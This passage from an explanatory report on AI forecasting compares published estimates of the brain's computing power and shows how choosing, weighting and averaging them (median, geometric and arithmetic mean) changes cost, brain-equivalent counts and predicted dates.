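
| Estimate for the brain | Cost per hour at 2023 prices |
|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | $0.25 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | $2.50 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | $250 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | $250,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | $2.5 million |

At Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s, the arithmetic was already cheap enough in 2023, but memory could still make a single system expensive. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s, which would cost roughly $3,000 an hour. Those chips could do the arithmetic for 1,250 such systems, so the cost would fall back to $2.50 an hour per system if all the systems could share one set of stored weights.

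Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of the cost falling below $25 an hour by 2043 at 16 percent, and the chance that chip and power production will expand enough at 46 percent. If the low brain estimates are right and both steps are certain, their overall forecast rises from 0.4 percent to about 5 percent. It remains low because they also multiply by the probabilities of achieving cheap robots and faster learning, and of avoiding wars, regulation and other obstacles.

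### Counting brains and digital minds in 2026

More recent authors have used brain estimates to express the world's computing capacity as a number of brains. Sharma takes 10^16 FLOP/s as the computing power of one brain, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and calls it a rough yardstick. If humanity devoted its whole energy supply to AI at an efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule, it could run 2×10^25 FLOP/s, the equivalent of two billion brains.

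Sharma describes the uncertainty as at least a factor of ten either way, which covers the stated range but not the wider disagreement about the brain. At 10^14 FLOP/s per brain, the same energy would support 200 billion brain-equivalents, and at 10^21 it would support only 20,000. Sharma also estimates that data centres ran between 1.8×10^21 and 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s of AI computing in 2024. At 10^21 per brain, that total would have matched about two to eleven human brains.

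In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities tries to predict how many AI systems will have traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence. He makes one forecast from likely demand and another from the supply of chips. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

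His forecast of the number of digital minds from the supply of chips depends on how much computing power each mind needs. If each needs ten times more than he expects, the same chips can support a tenth as many. But he defines a digital mind by how a system behaves, so the right figure is the computing power of AI systems that behave that way, which may differ greatly from a brain's. He also expects demand to limit their number more than chip supply will.

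### Choosing which estimates to combine

Anyone who wants a single forecast has to decide how much weight to give each estimate. Weighting them all equally is the simplest method, but it works badly. The thirteen published figures listed near the start of the report have an average exponent of about 19, which suggests 10^19 FLOP/s. That average includes figures for molecular simulations and Sandberg's energy limit, which is an upper bound and was not meant as a best guess.

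A forecaster interested in task performance should first discard estimates that measure something else. These are the emulations, the counts of molecules, the energy limit and Kurzweil's simulation of a personality. Carlsmith's median should go too, because he derived it partly from the other methods. Six figures remain: Freitas's, Merkle's, Bostrom's, Kurzweil's lower one and two of Moravec's. Their exponents average about 14.4, which corresponds to 2.5×10^14 operations per second. This selection lowers the estimate by almost five orders of magnitude without any new evidence about the brain. Someone planning an emulation would make the opposite selection and set aside the evidence from AI systems.

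Even those six are far from independent. Two are by Moravec, and the later one replaced the earlier. Merkle, Freitas and Bostrom all counted synaptic events, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe the estimates of Cotra, Carlsmith and the chip company Cerebras as "somewhat convergent", but Cotra's brain estimate draws on Carlsmith's work, and Cerebras also started by matching parameters to synapses. A fairer approach is to give each method a share of the weight and divide that share among the authors who used it.

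Averaging the exponents of the estimates is better than averaging the estimates themselves. If one method gives 10^14 and an equally good one gives 10^18, averaging the numbers gives about 5×10^17, so the lower estimate has almost no effect. Averaging the exponents gives 10^16, which is a factor of 100 from each estimate. This suits estimates whose errors multiply, as they do when an estimate is the product of a synapse count, a firing rate and a number of FLOP.

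A forecaster should keep some probability for requirements far above the best guess. Cotra reserves an extra 10 percent for this, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow a 20 percent chance that the computing power AI needs will differ from their brain estimate by a factor of more than 10,000 in either direction. For cognitive tasks, the recent success of AI systems is a reason to give very high requirements less probability than in 2020, but not to rule them out.

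### A worked mixture

The following example is an illustration and not a new estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent probability to a requirement of 10^15 FLOP/s, 20 percent to 10^18 and 10 percent to 10^21. The median is 10^15, because the requirement is at least as likely as not to be no higher than that. The arithmetic mean is very different:

0.7 × 10^15 + 0.2 × 10^18 + 0.1 × 10^21 ≈ 10^20 FLOP/s

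The mean is 100,000 times the median, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent chance of 10^21. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, lies between them at 1.6×10^16. Small changes to the probabilities affect the three summaries in quite different ways:

| Probabilities | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at 10^15, 20% at 10^18, 10% at 10^21 | 10^15 | 1.6×10^16 | 10^20 |
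| Move 5 points from 10^21 to 10^15 | 10^15 | 8×10^15 | 5×10^19 |
| Move 60 points from 10^15 to 10^13 | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^20 |
| Move 0.1 points from 10^15 to 10^43 | 10^15 | 1.7×10^16 | 10^40 |

The last row shows a good reason to discard estimates of a different target before averaging. A one-in-a-thousand chance of needing a molecular simulation raises the arithmetic mean by 20 orders of magnitude but hardly changes the other two summaries. In the row above, the forecaster becomes much more optimistic, but the arithmetic mean stays the same.

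Treating each possibility as a single exact number also understates the difference between the median and the arithmetic mean. If each is instead a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the median rises only to about 4×10^15, while the mean rises to 1.4×10^21, which is higher than the centre of any of the curves.

The best way to summarize the estimates depends on the question. The arithmetic mean suits someone who has promised to pay for a brain-equivalent system however much computing power it needs. At $2.50 an hour for every 10^15 FLOP/s, the expected cost would be $250,000 an hour, even with a 70 percent chance that the actual cost is $2.50 an hour. The mean is of little use to a company that can decline to buy if the price is too high.

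Low estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain have the most influence on the expected number of brain-equivalents. To find that number, a forecaster should calculate the number of brains for each possible requirement and then average the results. With Sharma's figure of 2×10^25 FLOP/s for the available computing power, this method gives 14 billion brains, while dividing by the arithmetic mean of the requirement gives only 200,000. Predicted dates depend mostly on the exponents of the estimates, because computing power grows by a roughly constant factor each year.

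### From orders of magnitude to years

If computing power grows by a constant factor each year, the delay from a higher requirement is:

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

Forecasters can choose among several growth rates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips had been growing by about 27 percent a year. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by 3.6-fold a year according to Alexander's figures, because companies have also spent more and trained for longer. Including algorithmic progress raises the rate to 10.7-fold a year.

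| Extra requirement | Cheaper chips only (1.27-fold a year) | Largest training runs (3.6-fold) | With better algorithms (10.7-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 10 years | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| 3 orders, from 10^15 to 10^18 | 29 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 6 orders, from 10^15 to 10^21 | 58 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 28 orders, from 10^15 to 10^43 | 270 years | 50 years | 27 years |

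In the illustrative mixture, the average requirement is 1.2 orders of magnitude above 10^15. The average delay is therefore about two years at the growth rate of training runs, or twelve if the only change is falling chip prices. But there is a 10 percent chance that the delay is 11 years in the first case and 58 in the second.

Training runs can't keep growing 3.6-fold a year for long enough to cover the larger gaps. Over eleven years, cheaper chips would supply a factor of only about 13, and higher spending would have to supply the remaining factor of about 75,000. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $75 trillion, more than half of the world's yearly economic output.

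The delays may also be longer for training a system than for running one. If every tenfold increase in running computation means a hundredfold increase in training computation, as it can in Cotra's formula, each order of magnitude in the brain estimate takes twice as many years as the table shows. Cheaper chips would also help brain emulation, but the algorithmic progress in the last column comes from better ways to train AI models, which may do little for a program that must simulate every ion channel.
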